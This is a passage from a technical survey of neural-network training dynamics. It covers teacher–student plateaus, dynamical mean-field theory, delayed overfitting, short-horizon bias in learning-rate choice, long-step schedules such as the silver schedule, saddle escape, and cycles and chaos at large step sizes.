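When the student's weights are zero, R grows at a rate of about 0.45η. The rate is zero at R = Q = 1, because the student's weights then equal the teacher's.

Ren's one-step formula drops terms of order η², but here the η² term shrinks with N at the same rate as the first-order terms. It therefore becomes negligible only when η is small, however large the network is.

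### The plateau and the escape

Saad and Solla followed the equations for h = 3 and three perpendicular teacher vectors of length one. The error in the table is half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, and the plateau values are for small η.

| Stage | Overlap with "its own" teacher neuron | Overlap with the other two | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with tiny weights | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.5 |
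| Plateau | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.0203 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The student first learns what the teacher neurons have in common. All three student neurons come to point along the sum of the teacher vectors, which removes 96% of the error. Then progress stops, because to improve further, each student neuron must specialize in a different teacher neuron, and nothing yet distinguishes the student neurons from one another.

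The plateau is an unstable fixed point. If one overlap rises by a small amount r and the other two fall by r/2, the difference grows exponentially, by a factor of e every 21.7/η units of α. At η = 0.1 that is 217N examples. A random start gives asymmetries of about 1/√N, or 0.001 when N is a million. To reach 0.1 they must grow a hundredfold, which takes about a billion examples. The loss curve is flat for almost all of that time, although the student is steadily getting closer to leaving the plateau.

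Near the end of training, a different instability limits the learning rate η. Saad and Solla's formula for the largest η that still allows perfect imitation simplifies to √3π/h, to first order in 1/h. Above this limit, the student can't settle at the teacher's weights.

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) made the derivation rigorous in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. They proved that, up to any fixed α = T, the expected distance between the actual order parameters and the solution of the equations is at most C(T)/√N. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, fresh examples, a fixed number of hidden neurons, and an activation that is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out ReLU. With N = 784 and four teacher neurons, a single SGD run was already close to the predicted curve.

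The theorem does not cover the escape from the plateau. If every student–teacher overlap starts at exactly zero, the equations treat all teacher neurons alike forever, so the plateau never ends. A real network escapes because it has asymmetries of order 1/√N, but the time this takes grows with log N and so exceeds any fixed T when N is large enough. Saad and Solla avoided this problem by starting the equations from tiny, unequal overlaps.

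Goldt and colleagues also predicted where training ends when the labels are noisy. Suppose that only the first layer trains and the student has L more neurons than the teacher's M. For small η and noise of variance σ², the final error is

(σ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

Each surplus neuron picks up noise and adds to the error. When the teacher has two neurons, a student with five neurons has about 3.6 times the final error of a student with two. When both layers train, the error of these networks with S-shaped activation functions no longer increases with size.

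The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, so the reduction works best for narrow students. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, let the width k grow in proportion to the input dimension and tracked the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one. Early in training, two order parameters are enough, because the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Once neurons specialize, Zhou and colleagues found no small closed system, but they still estimated that specialization happens after about kʳ/(log k)^(r−2) examples, where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. For r = 3, a tenfold increase in width requires hundreds of times as many examples.

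### When training reuses its data

Step 3 of the derivation requires examples that training has not used before. When training reuses an example, the weights already depend on it, so the activations no longer follow the simple Gaussian distribution. The subsequent dynamics then depend on the training history as well as on the current overlaps.

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which physicists developed for disordered magnets, handles this memory. Its inputs are the architecture, the loss, the learning rule, the distributions of the data and the initial weights, and the ratio of examples to input dimensions. It replaces the whole network with one typical weight w, or one weight per hidden neuron, that obeys an equation of the form

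dw/dt = −λ(t)w(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M(t, s)w(s) ds + ζ(t)

plus a pull towards the target direction. The integral is the memory: a change in w at time s altered the errors on the training examples, and those errors push back on w at time t. The random force ζ represents all the other weights and the data.

λ, M and the covariance of ζ are not known in advance, because they depend on averages over many copies of w and over solutions of a companion equation for the error on one typical training example. A theorist can guess them, simulate many copies of w, recompute the averages and repeat until the values stop changing. The solution is then self-consistent, meaning that the forces produce the same statistics that define them. It gives the training and test error over time, and the correlations between the weights at any two times.

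This can require a lot of computation. According to Zhou and colleagues, the versions for wide networks on a fixed training set use kernels that cover every pair of examples at every pair of times. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, one such kernel has 10¹² entries.

In full-batch training, the randomness comes only from the data and the initial weights. Minibatches add the random order of the examples. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) derives a rigorous DMFT for SGD on models whose output depends on a few projections of the input. It treats a fixed number of passes through the data, as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. In this limit, the examples affect training through a Poisson process, a sequence of separate jumps at random times. Neither gradient flow nor the stochastic differential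 equation of the temperature analogy has these jumps. The jumps stop mattering when the learning rate is small compared with a power of the number of examples.

*High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) applies DMFT to the stochastic differential equation. The resulting equations cover two-layer networks and include one-pass SGD and high-dimensional linear regression as special cases.

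### Learning first, overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used DMFT to study when a network starts to fit the noise in its labels. Each label is a function of a Gaussian input's component along a single direction u, plus noise. The network has m hidden neurons with unit-length weight vectors, and its output is the average of their activations, each multiplied by an output weight aᵢ. Training follows gradient flow on a fixed dataset. When the initial size of the aᵢ doesn't depend on m, training has three stages, with time measured in units where learning u takes a fixed time.

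| Time | Output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a constant | Stay moderate | Falls | Falls with it |
| Between a constant and m | Grow slowly | Falls slowly | Roughly level |
| From about m onwards | Reach order √m | Goes to zero | Rises |

A network of this type can fit pure noise only if its output weights are of order √m. They start far smaller and, after the first stage, grow at a rate of only about 1/m. In the last stage, the hidden neurons' overlap with u also falls to order 1/√m, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The network then predicts new data no better than a kernel method that never learned u. Stopping at the end of the first stage gives the best model. If the output weights start at order √m instead, training skips some or all of the feature learning.

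Overfitting therefore starts later in wider networks when the ratio of examples to parameters is fixed. Under this condition, a network that is twice as wide also gets twice as much data, so the result need not contradict the usual intuition about large models.

The DMFT describes a version of the problem in which Gaussian random functions replace the fitting errors. Montanari and Urbani worked out the stages partly by solving its equations numerically. SGD on actual networks with 200 inputs matched the predicted curves well, despite the Gaussian approximation and the difference between SGD and gradient flow. They proved less about the original network. They showed that, with bounded activations and moderate initial output weights, the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the DMFT predicts overfitting at a time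 of around 10,000.

### Spectral transitions and a bulk-boundary split

Two other recent approaches borrow from physics, with weaker results so far. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the singular values of a weight matrix. In a large random matrix, these values fill a continuous band. Training adds a signal to the matrix. At the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, the signal becomes strong enough that one value separates from the band and its direction lines up with what the network is learning.

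Their solvable case is a linear student matrix W with a teacher matrix W\* of rank one, squared error and unlimited data. A step gives

W → (1 − η)W + ηW\*

After t steps, the random part has shrunk to (1 − η)ᵗ of its initial size and the teacher's part has grown to 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ. For an N × N matrix whose entries start with variance 1/N, the signal separates when 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ exceeds (1 − η)ᵗ. With η = 0.1, this happens at step 7.

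The loss, however, falls by 19% at step 7, as it does at every other step. The transition marks when the signal becomes detectable in the spectrum, while learning proceeds smoothly from the start. The paper's phase diagram also labels every η above 1 as a large-step phase, although the linear model still converges up to η = 2. For nonlinear networks and real datasets, it relies on simulations, which show a similar pattern. An earlier study, *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), used networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and trained only the middle matrix.

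*Bulk-boundary decomposition of neural networks* (Lee, Lee and Yi, 2025) rewrites the equations of training for a deep network by replacing each bias with the total input to its neuron. The Lagrangian, the function from which physicists derive equations of motion, then splits into a "bulk" part that depends only on the architecture and a "boundary" part that contains the data and acts at the first and last layers. The paper uses this split to derive a continuity equation, in which the energy at a neuron changes through dissipation and flow to and from the neighbouring layers.

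The algebra makes the layer-by-layer structure explicit, but it's unclear what the energy corresponds to in practice. Lee and colleagues treat SGD as the motion of a heavily damped object, so their energy includes a kinetic term, whereas plain SGD has no inertia. Their new variables also depend on the current input, which SGD replaces at every step. Lee and colleagues leave empirical tests for future work.

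### What the averages leave out

The successful methods in this family describe training from random initialization to the end, including feature learning, but only for typical behaviour in large systems with random data. Convergence proofs based on the mean-field limit of wide networks involve a similar trade-off, but they are meant to guarantee something about the endpoint rather than give a curve for the whole run.

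The average error on Saad and Solla's plateau does not show how much the error varies between inputs. An error of 0.0203 means that the student's output is typically off by about 0.20. The student is exactly right on an input that gives the three teacher neurons activations yₙ of 1, −1 and 0, but on an input that gives them 2, −1 and −1, the student outputs 0 and the teacher −0.41. The general equations also do not determine which student neuron will specialize in which teacher neuron, since that depends on the particular initialization.

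Real data poses a harder problem than individual predictions. The derivations above assume inputs with independent components, but the components of text and photographs are far from independent. Huang and Deng identify finite width and finite data as the key frontier beyond the idealized limits, and stress that each approximation needs an explicit range of validity.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

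Simon and colleagues see such work as part of an emerging science, learning mechanics, that should do for training what mechanics does for moving bodies. They ask for theories that start from the actual training rule, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and have clearly stated limits. Worst-case guarantees are often loose, partly because they must cover networks and datasets that nobody would use. An average-case prediction can be sharp, but it risks being wrong. One of their examples is the central flow, which predicts the size of an optimizer's oscillations. By the same standard, Saad and Solla's equations do well in the setting they describe, while the bulk-boundary decomposition has not yet produced a prediction that anyone has tested.

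Much of the programme depends on Simon and colleagues' Discretization Hypothesis, which treats a practical network as a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere on a grid. If so, finite size should save computation but generally make performance worse. The hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained in another way. Simon and colleagues concede that no one has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

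Critics object that this kind of theory has limited application to frontier language models and mostly explains what experiments had already found. Its best practical success is a set of rules for changing the learning rate and initial weights with a network's width, which let engineers tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Critics reply that engineers could have found these rules by trial and error or from toy models. A related objection is that a model's ability to generalize must reflect structure in its data, so the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training.

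Simon and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and they point to uses that don't require one: the width rules, data attribution based on the tangent kernel, and some newer optimizers. They call these "local theories" of small pieces of deep learning. On data, they answer that the field needs both theories, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They answer the complaint that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that researchers have only recently had successful large networks to measure.

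These replies show more convincingly that the theory is useful than that it applies widely. None of the examples predicts how a particular language model will answer a particular prompt. Simon and colleagues don't promise such predictions, and leave a model's high-level behaviour to studies closer to biology and psychology. They do propose a hard test within the theory's scope. The test loss of large models falls as a power of model size, amount of data and computation, and a successful theory should predict the exponents before anyone trains the models. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.

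## Where correct local results mislead about the whole run

A correct result about one step or one neighbourhood can lead to a false conclusion about the whole run when something assumed to be fixed changes during training. Most of the examples in this section are small enough to check by hand. Some are convex problems with a single minimum, so this kind of error can occur even without the complexity of neural networks.

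### The best next step can start a poor run

Choosing each learning rate η to lower the loss as much as possible on the next step is the best policy for a one-step run, but over a longer run it can be far worse than a policy that raises the loss at first.

In one example, gradient descent starts at x = 10 and y = 0 on the loss ½(0.01x² + y²), with random noise of variance 1 added to the y-component of every gradient. The loss starts at 0.5, all of it from the flat x direction. The step size that lowers the expected loss most in one step is η ≈ 0.01, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.49995. A larger step would reduce x faster but add more noise to y. Choosing η this way at every step keeps it below 0.02, and after 1,000 steps the expected loss is still about 0.36.

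If η is 1 for the first 900 steps, the expected loss nearly doubles to 0.99 on the first step, because y starts jumping around. Meanwhile x shrinks by 1% per step and is negligible by step 900. Lowering η to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/101 over the last 100 steps averages out the noise in y, and the run ends with an expected loss of about 0.005.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, called this problem short-horizon bias. They compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps on a noisy quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions. The greedy choice ended with an expected loss of 63.86, the best fixed values with 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 with 4.25. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps to make progress in the flat directions, then began to lower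 it. It made little early progress in the steep directions.

They also proved that on a noisy quadratic with only one direction, the greedy learning rate is optimal for a run of any length. The expected loss in that case depends only on the average squared distance from the minimum, and a smaller distance now is better for every later step. With two directions, the same loss can come from a large error in the flat direction or from noise in the steep one. The noise can be removed quickly later, while the error in the flat direction is slow to reduce, but a one-step objective gives both the same value.

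The bias also appeared in neural networks. Wu and colleagues tuned two learning-rate schedules for a small network on MNIST, one to minimize the training loss after 100 steps and the other after 20,000. When they ran both for 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher, although the gap in classification error was less drastic. When they tuned the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, it collapsed to very small values. Using the same minibatch for all five steps removed the noise from the forecast but made the learning rate so large that training became unstable.

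Greedy rules can also fail when there is no minibatch noise. In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) tested two classical rules for choosing the learning rate η in full-batch training. One was a line search, which looks for a step that lowers the loss sufficiently. The other minimized the second-order approximation of the loss along the gradient. Both did worse in the long run than a well-tuned constant learning rate. During training, the chosen η fell by three orders of magnitude while the sharpness S kept rising, and the product ηS stayed just below the stability threshold of 2.

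Roulet and colleagues explain this with a simple model of self-stabilization, in which an oscillation of size x pushes the sharpness down:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜSₜ)xₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + ηₜ(a − bxₜ²)

Here a and b are positive constants. With a constant η, the term −bx² keeps the sharpness near 2/η. Suppose instead that a tuner always sets ηₜ = 1.9/Sₜ. Every step is then stable and shrinks x by 10%, so the −bx² term fades and no longer holds the sharpness down, and S² grows by about 3.8a per step. With a = 2 and a starting sharpness of 190, the tuner starts at η = 0.01. After a million steps, the sharpness is about 2,760 and η has fallen to 0.0007.

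The paper's rule, CDAT, multiplies the second greedy rule's step by a factor between 1 and about 2. At a factor of 2, the second-order approximation predicts that the step won't lower the loss. Yet in full-batch training, factors close to 2 worked better than the greedy factor of 1 and could beat a tuned constant learning rate. With factors close to 2, the sharpness stopped rising, which allowed longer steps later.

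A learning-rate rule therefore has to account for how each step affects later ones. This is easy on a noisy quadratic, because the mean and variance of each coordinate determine everything that follows. Nobody knows all the quantities a rule would have to track for a neural network, but sharpness is clearly one of them.

### Steps that raise the loss can speed up a run

Even without noise or changing curvature, a gradient step that raises the loss can be the first of two steps that together reach the minimum. For the loss ½(x² + 4y²), starting at (1, 1), a step with learning rate 1 removes the error in x but sends y to −3, raising the loss from 2.5 to 18. A second step with learning rate ¼ then removes the error in y.

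| Learning rates | Starting loss | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then ¼ | 2.5 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.4 twice (best worst-case constant) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
| 0.318 twice (best constant from this start) | 2.5 | 0.379 | 0.119 |
| Greedy: 0.262, then 0.85 | 2.5 | 0.277 | 0.031 |

The constant step of 0.4 comes from a correct one-step theorem. If all curvatures lie between m and M, the step 2/(M + m) gives the best worst-case guarantee. It multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (M − m)/(M + m), which is 0.6 here. But repeating this step is not necessarily the best way to take two steps, because a short step does worst at curvature 1, a long step does worst at curvature 4, and a single direction can't have both curvatures. Altschuler and Parrilo (2026), in *Stepsize Hedging*, call the combination of short and long steps "hedging".

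The pair (1, ¼) eliminates the error only because its steps are the reciprocals of the two curvatures. At a curvature of 2.5, it leaves 0.56 of the error, which is worse than the 0.36 guaranteed by two steps of 0.4. In 1953, David Young found the best predetermined steps for quadratics whose curvatures could be anywhere in a range. For the range from 1 to 4, the best two steps are about 0.28 and 0.69, in either order, and they are guaranteed to leave at most 0.22 of the error.

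Young's steps can fail when the curvature varies from place to place. For example, suppose a convex function has its minimum at zero, with curvature 4 to the right and 1 to the left. Starting from x = 1, a step of 0.69 overshoots to −1.78. The slope there is gentle, so a step of 0.28 brings x back only to −1.28, further from the minimum than it started. In *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I* (2023), Altschuler and Parrilo report that when the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, repeating Young's two steps in either order can make gradient descent diverge.

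For this wider class of functions, they prove that the best two steps for curvatures between 1 and 4 are ⅓ and then ½, which together guarantee a factor of ⅓, slightly better than 0.36. The order of the steps now matters. On the lopsided function, ⅓ then ½ takes x from 1 to −0.17, while ½ then ⅓ takes it to −0.67.

The gain grows with the number of steps. The silver schedule, which Altschuler and Parrilo built from the two-step solution, gets its name from the silver ratio ρ = 1 + √2. For convex losses with smoothness constant β, step number t has length (1 + ρ^(ν−1))/β, where ν is the number of times 2 divides t. In units of 1/β, the schedule begins

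1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41, 6.83, …

*Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging II* (2023), by Altschuler and Parrilo, analyzes a gradient descent schedule in which every fourth step is longer than 2/β, so the descent lemma can't guarantee that this step lowers the loss. The paper proves that the number of steps needed to reach an error ε still grows only as ε^(−0.7864), compared with ε^(−1) for a constant step.

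Two other results from 2023 also rely on long steps. Grimmer (2023), in *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, used a computer to certify repeating patterns of step sizes, including a 127-step pattern whose longest step is 370/β. If D bounds the distance to the minimum, this pattern guarantees an excess loss of at most about βD²/(5.83T) after T steps. That is better than the textbook guarantee of βD²/(2T), but worse than the guarantee close to βD²/(8T) that sharper analyses give for constant steps just below 2/β. Grimmer's patterns are therefore better evidence that long steps can be safe than that they are faster in the worst case, although they converged faster than steps of 1/β on random least-squares problems. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, then improved the exponent, with a guaranteed error proportional to 1/T^1.0564.

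Researchers have since settled how much step sizes alone can speed up gradient descent. *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, September 2026) proved that no predetermined schedule of nonnegative steps can have a better exponent than the silver schedule. It also proved that if the stopping time isn't known in advance, the best exponent drops to about 1.1195, which an earlier schedule had already reached. *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (Jeong and Hong, November 2026) closed the remaining gap for a known stopping time up to a constant factor, and showed that negative steps don't help either.

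| Method, for convex losses | Error after n steps | Increase in steps for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 1/n | 10 times |
| Best schedule, unknown stopping time | 1/n^1.1195 | 7.8 times |
| Silver schedule | 1/n^1.2716 | 6.1 times |
| Nesterov's momentum method | 1/n² | 3.2 times |

A proof that bounds each step separately can't find this speed-up. It multiplies the worst factor for the first step by the worst factor for the second, even when no single function produces both. The silver proof instead uses inequalities that connect every pair of points the run visits:

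L(θᵢ) ≥ L(θⱼ) + ∇L(θⱼ)·(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ‖∇L(θᵢ) − ∇L(θⱼ)‖²/(2β)

These inequalities limit how much the function's behaviour can change between a short step and a later long one. Altschuler and Parrilo combine two copies of the proof for n steps into a proof for about 2n steps, so the argument doesn't get harder as the run gets longer.

The inequalities hold only for convex losses. Grimmer notes that people have trained neural networks with schedules that include periodic long steps, but that explaining the effect of these schedules would require new techniques for non-convex losses and gradient noise.

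### Gradient descent avoids saddles, but perhaps not soon

A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that if the loss is smooth and η is below 1/β, gradient descent from a random start converges to a strict saddle with probability zero.

1. Near the saddle, a step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηh, where h is the eigenvalue. If h is negative, the displacement grows.
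2. By the stable manifold theorem, the points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space. Such a surface has zero volume.
3. Any run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after finitely many steps. When η < 1/β, each update is invertible, so the starting points that land there after t steps also have zero volume, and so do those for all values of t together.

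The first two steps are local, and the third correctly extends them to every starting point. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to saddles that form continuous sets. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covered other algorithms, including block coordinate descent.

The third step was the weak point for neural networks, because no global β exists. An update can also compress a whole region into a point, as on the parabola ½Sx², where η = 1/S sends every starting point to zero. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proved that for almost every learning rate, large or small, this kind of collapse doesn't happen. The theorem covers SGD and networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, including those with piecewise analytic activations such as ReLU.

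To conclude that training avoids saddles, one must also show that the set of saddles has zero volume. For networks with more parameters than examples, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cite proofs only for smooth activations. ReLU networks also have a region of positive volume where every hidden neuron is inactive on every training example, so the hidden weights get no gradient. The points in this region aren't strict saddles, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

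Even where the avoidance theorem applies, it doesn't limit how long a run can stay near a saddle. If the curvature in the escape direction is −1 and η = 0.1, the displacement grows by 10% per step. Growing from 10⁻⁴ to 1 takes about 97 steps, and growing from 10⁻⁸ to 1 takes only about 193. A single saddle therefore causes a long delay only if the run starts extremely close to the surface that leads into it.

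A series of saddles can cause a much longer delay. Suppose each saddle has its own escape direction, and the displacement in that direction shrinks by 10% per step until the run reaches that saddle, then grows by 10% per step. If leaving the first saddle takes 100 steps, the displacement for the second has by then shrunk from 1 to about 0.00003, and takes about 110 steps to grow back. By then, the displacement for the third has been shrinking for 210 steps. The total time slightly more than doubles with each saddle, and reaches about 140 million steps by the twentieth.

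Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, proved that exponentially long delays can occur on well-behaved functions with fairly natural random starting points. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives an example with only two variables.

Adding a little random noise removes the exponential delay. In the series of saddles, noise that keeps every displacement at about 10⁻⁴ or more limits each escape to about 100 steps, so twenty saddles take about 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues contrast plain gradient descent with a randomly perturbed version that provably finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. The noise only has to provide the initial displacement from the saddle, because the loss falls along the rest of the escape path, whereas leaving a minimum requires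 climbing a barrier. If each escape also lowers the loss by some fixed amount, the starting loss limits the number of escapes, by the same argument as in the descent lemma.

*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that SGD also avoids strict saddles with probability 1. But the noise has to push in an escape direction, which minibatch noise doesn't always do. For example, minibatch noise can't separate hidden neurons that start out identical, but independent noise on each weight can. Even rounding errors can be enough. In *Gradient Descent as a Perceptron Algorithm*, Tyurin (2026) found a set of starting points from which an idealized training algorithm provably never moves, but on a computer it escaped because the arithmetic was inexact.

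### A stable minimum need not attract every start

If the sharpness at a minimum is below 2/η, gradient descent converges from any start close enough to it. From farther away, gradient descent can fail to converge even when the loss is convex and has only one minimum. This can happen, for example, in a logistic regression with one parameter w.

The dataset has 220 examples with input 1 and label +1, and one outlier with input 100 and label −1. The total loss is

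L(w) = 220 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(100w))

The loss has its minimum at w ≈ 0.18, where the curvature is about 54.5, so the local threshold is η ≈ 0.037. With η = 0.032, a run that starts at 0.2 converges quickly. A run that starts at 0, the usual choice for logistic regression, moves to 1.92, then −0.38, then 3.80, and eventually settles into a cycle of −0.09, 3.59 and 0.58.

The local calculation fails because it leaves out the outlier's effect near w = 0, where the outlier's loss bends sharply and adds up to 2,500 to the curvature. At the minimum, the outlier's loss is nearly a straight line, so it adds almost nothing. The largest curvature anywhere is 2,555, so the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss only for η below 2/2,555, or about 0.0008. That is about 40 times smaller than the learning rate in the example. Below that value there can be no cycles, because a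 cycle would have to return to an earlier loss.

In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024), Meng, Orvieto and colleagues proved that with one parameter, gradient descent converges from every start if η is below half the local threshold. For any η between half the threshold and the threshold itself, they showed how to construct a dataset with a stable cycle. With more parameters, cycles can occur even below half the threshold. A 2025 follow-up by Meng and colleagues considered inputs that all have the same length, which excludes the outlier above. This restriction prevents cycles below the threshold when there is one parameter, but not in general.

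These cycles require data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. On separable data, logistic regression converges at any learning rate η, although the loss may go up and down before it does. Tyurin shows that as η goes to infinity, gradient descent from a zero start turns into a version of the 1958 perceptron algorithm. For n examples with inputs bᵢ and labels yᵢ = ±1, each step adds yᵢbᵢ/n to the weight vector for every example i that the model misclassifies. A classical argument then limits the number of steps.

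1. Separability means that some unit vector v satisfies yᵢbᵢ·v ≥ ω > 0 for every example. If a fraction k of the examples is misclassified, the step raises the weight vector's component along v by at least kω.
2. The misclassified examples point away from the current weight vector or at right angles to it. If no input is longer than R, the step therefore adds at most k²R², and so at most kR², to the squared length.
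3. Let C be the sum of k over all the steps. Leaving aside the first step, which changes only the constants, the component along v is at least Cω and the length is at most R√C. A component can't exceed the length, so C ≤ R²/ω².
4. Until the model separates the data, k is at least 1/n. Training therefore needs at most about nR²/ω² steps.

The loss can rise during such a run, but the component along v never falls. This gives a global guarantee that doesn't require small steps, though it depends on a property of the data. Training can also be slow. At the best learning rate Tyurin tried, which was 10, the linear model needed about 330,000 steps to separate the two classes in a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

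When η is above the local threshold, the minimum is no longer stable, and a run that stays bounded can behave in more complicated ways. Take the toy network with loss ½(ab − 1)² and start with both weights equal to x. They stay equal, and each step gives

x → x + ηx(1 − x²)

At the minimum x = 1 the sharpness is 2, so the threshold is η = 1.

| η | What happens from x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | x converges to 1 |
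| 1.1 | x ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12 |
| 2 | x stays between −√2 and √2 but never settles or repeats |

The last case is chaotic because each step triples any error in the angle φ, where x = √2 cos φ. One step at η = 2 takes x to −√2 cos 3φ. An error of 10⁻¹⁴ therefore makes the position unpredictable after about 30 steps. But the long-run average of the network's output ab is still predictable, and for almost every starting point in this range it is exactly 1, the target.

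Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar computed a similar sequence for a small two-layer ReLU network. As the learning rate η increased, new periodic orbits appeared and the old ones became unstable. Of two runs with the same starting weights but different learning rates, one converged and the other kept oscillating.

Large learning rates can also make training diverge. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained small networks many times while varying two settings, such as the learning rates of two layers, and mapped which combinations diverged. The boundary between convergence and divergence was fractal in every configuration he tested, with new detail at every magnification over more than ten orders of magnitude. Close to such a boundary, changing a learning rate in its tenth decimal place can determine whether a run converges, although a change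 that small has no such effect well inside the convergent region.
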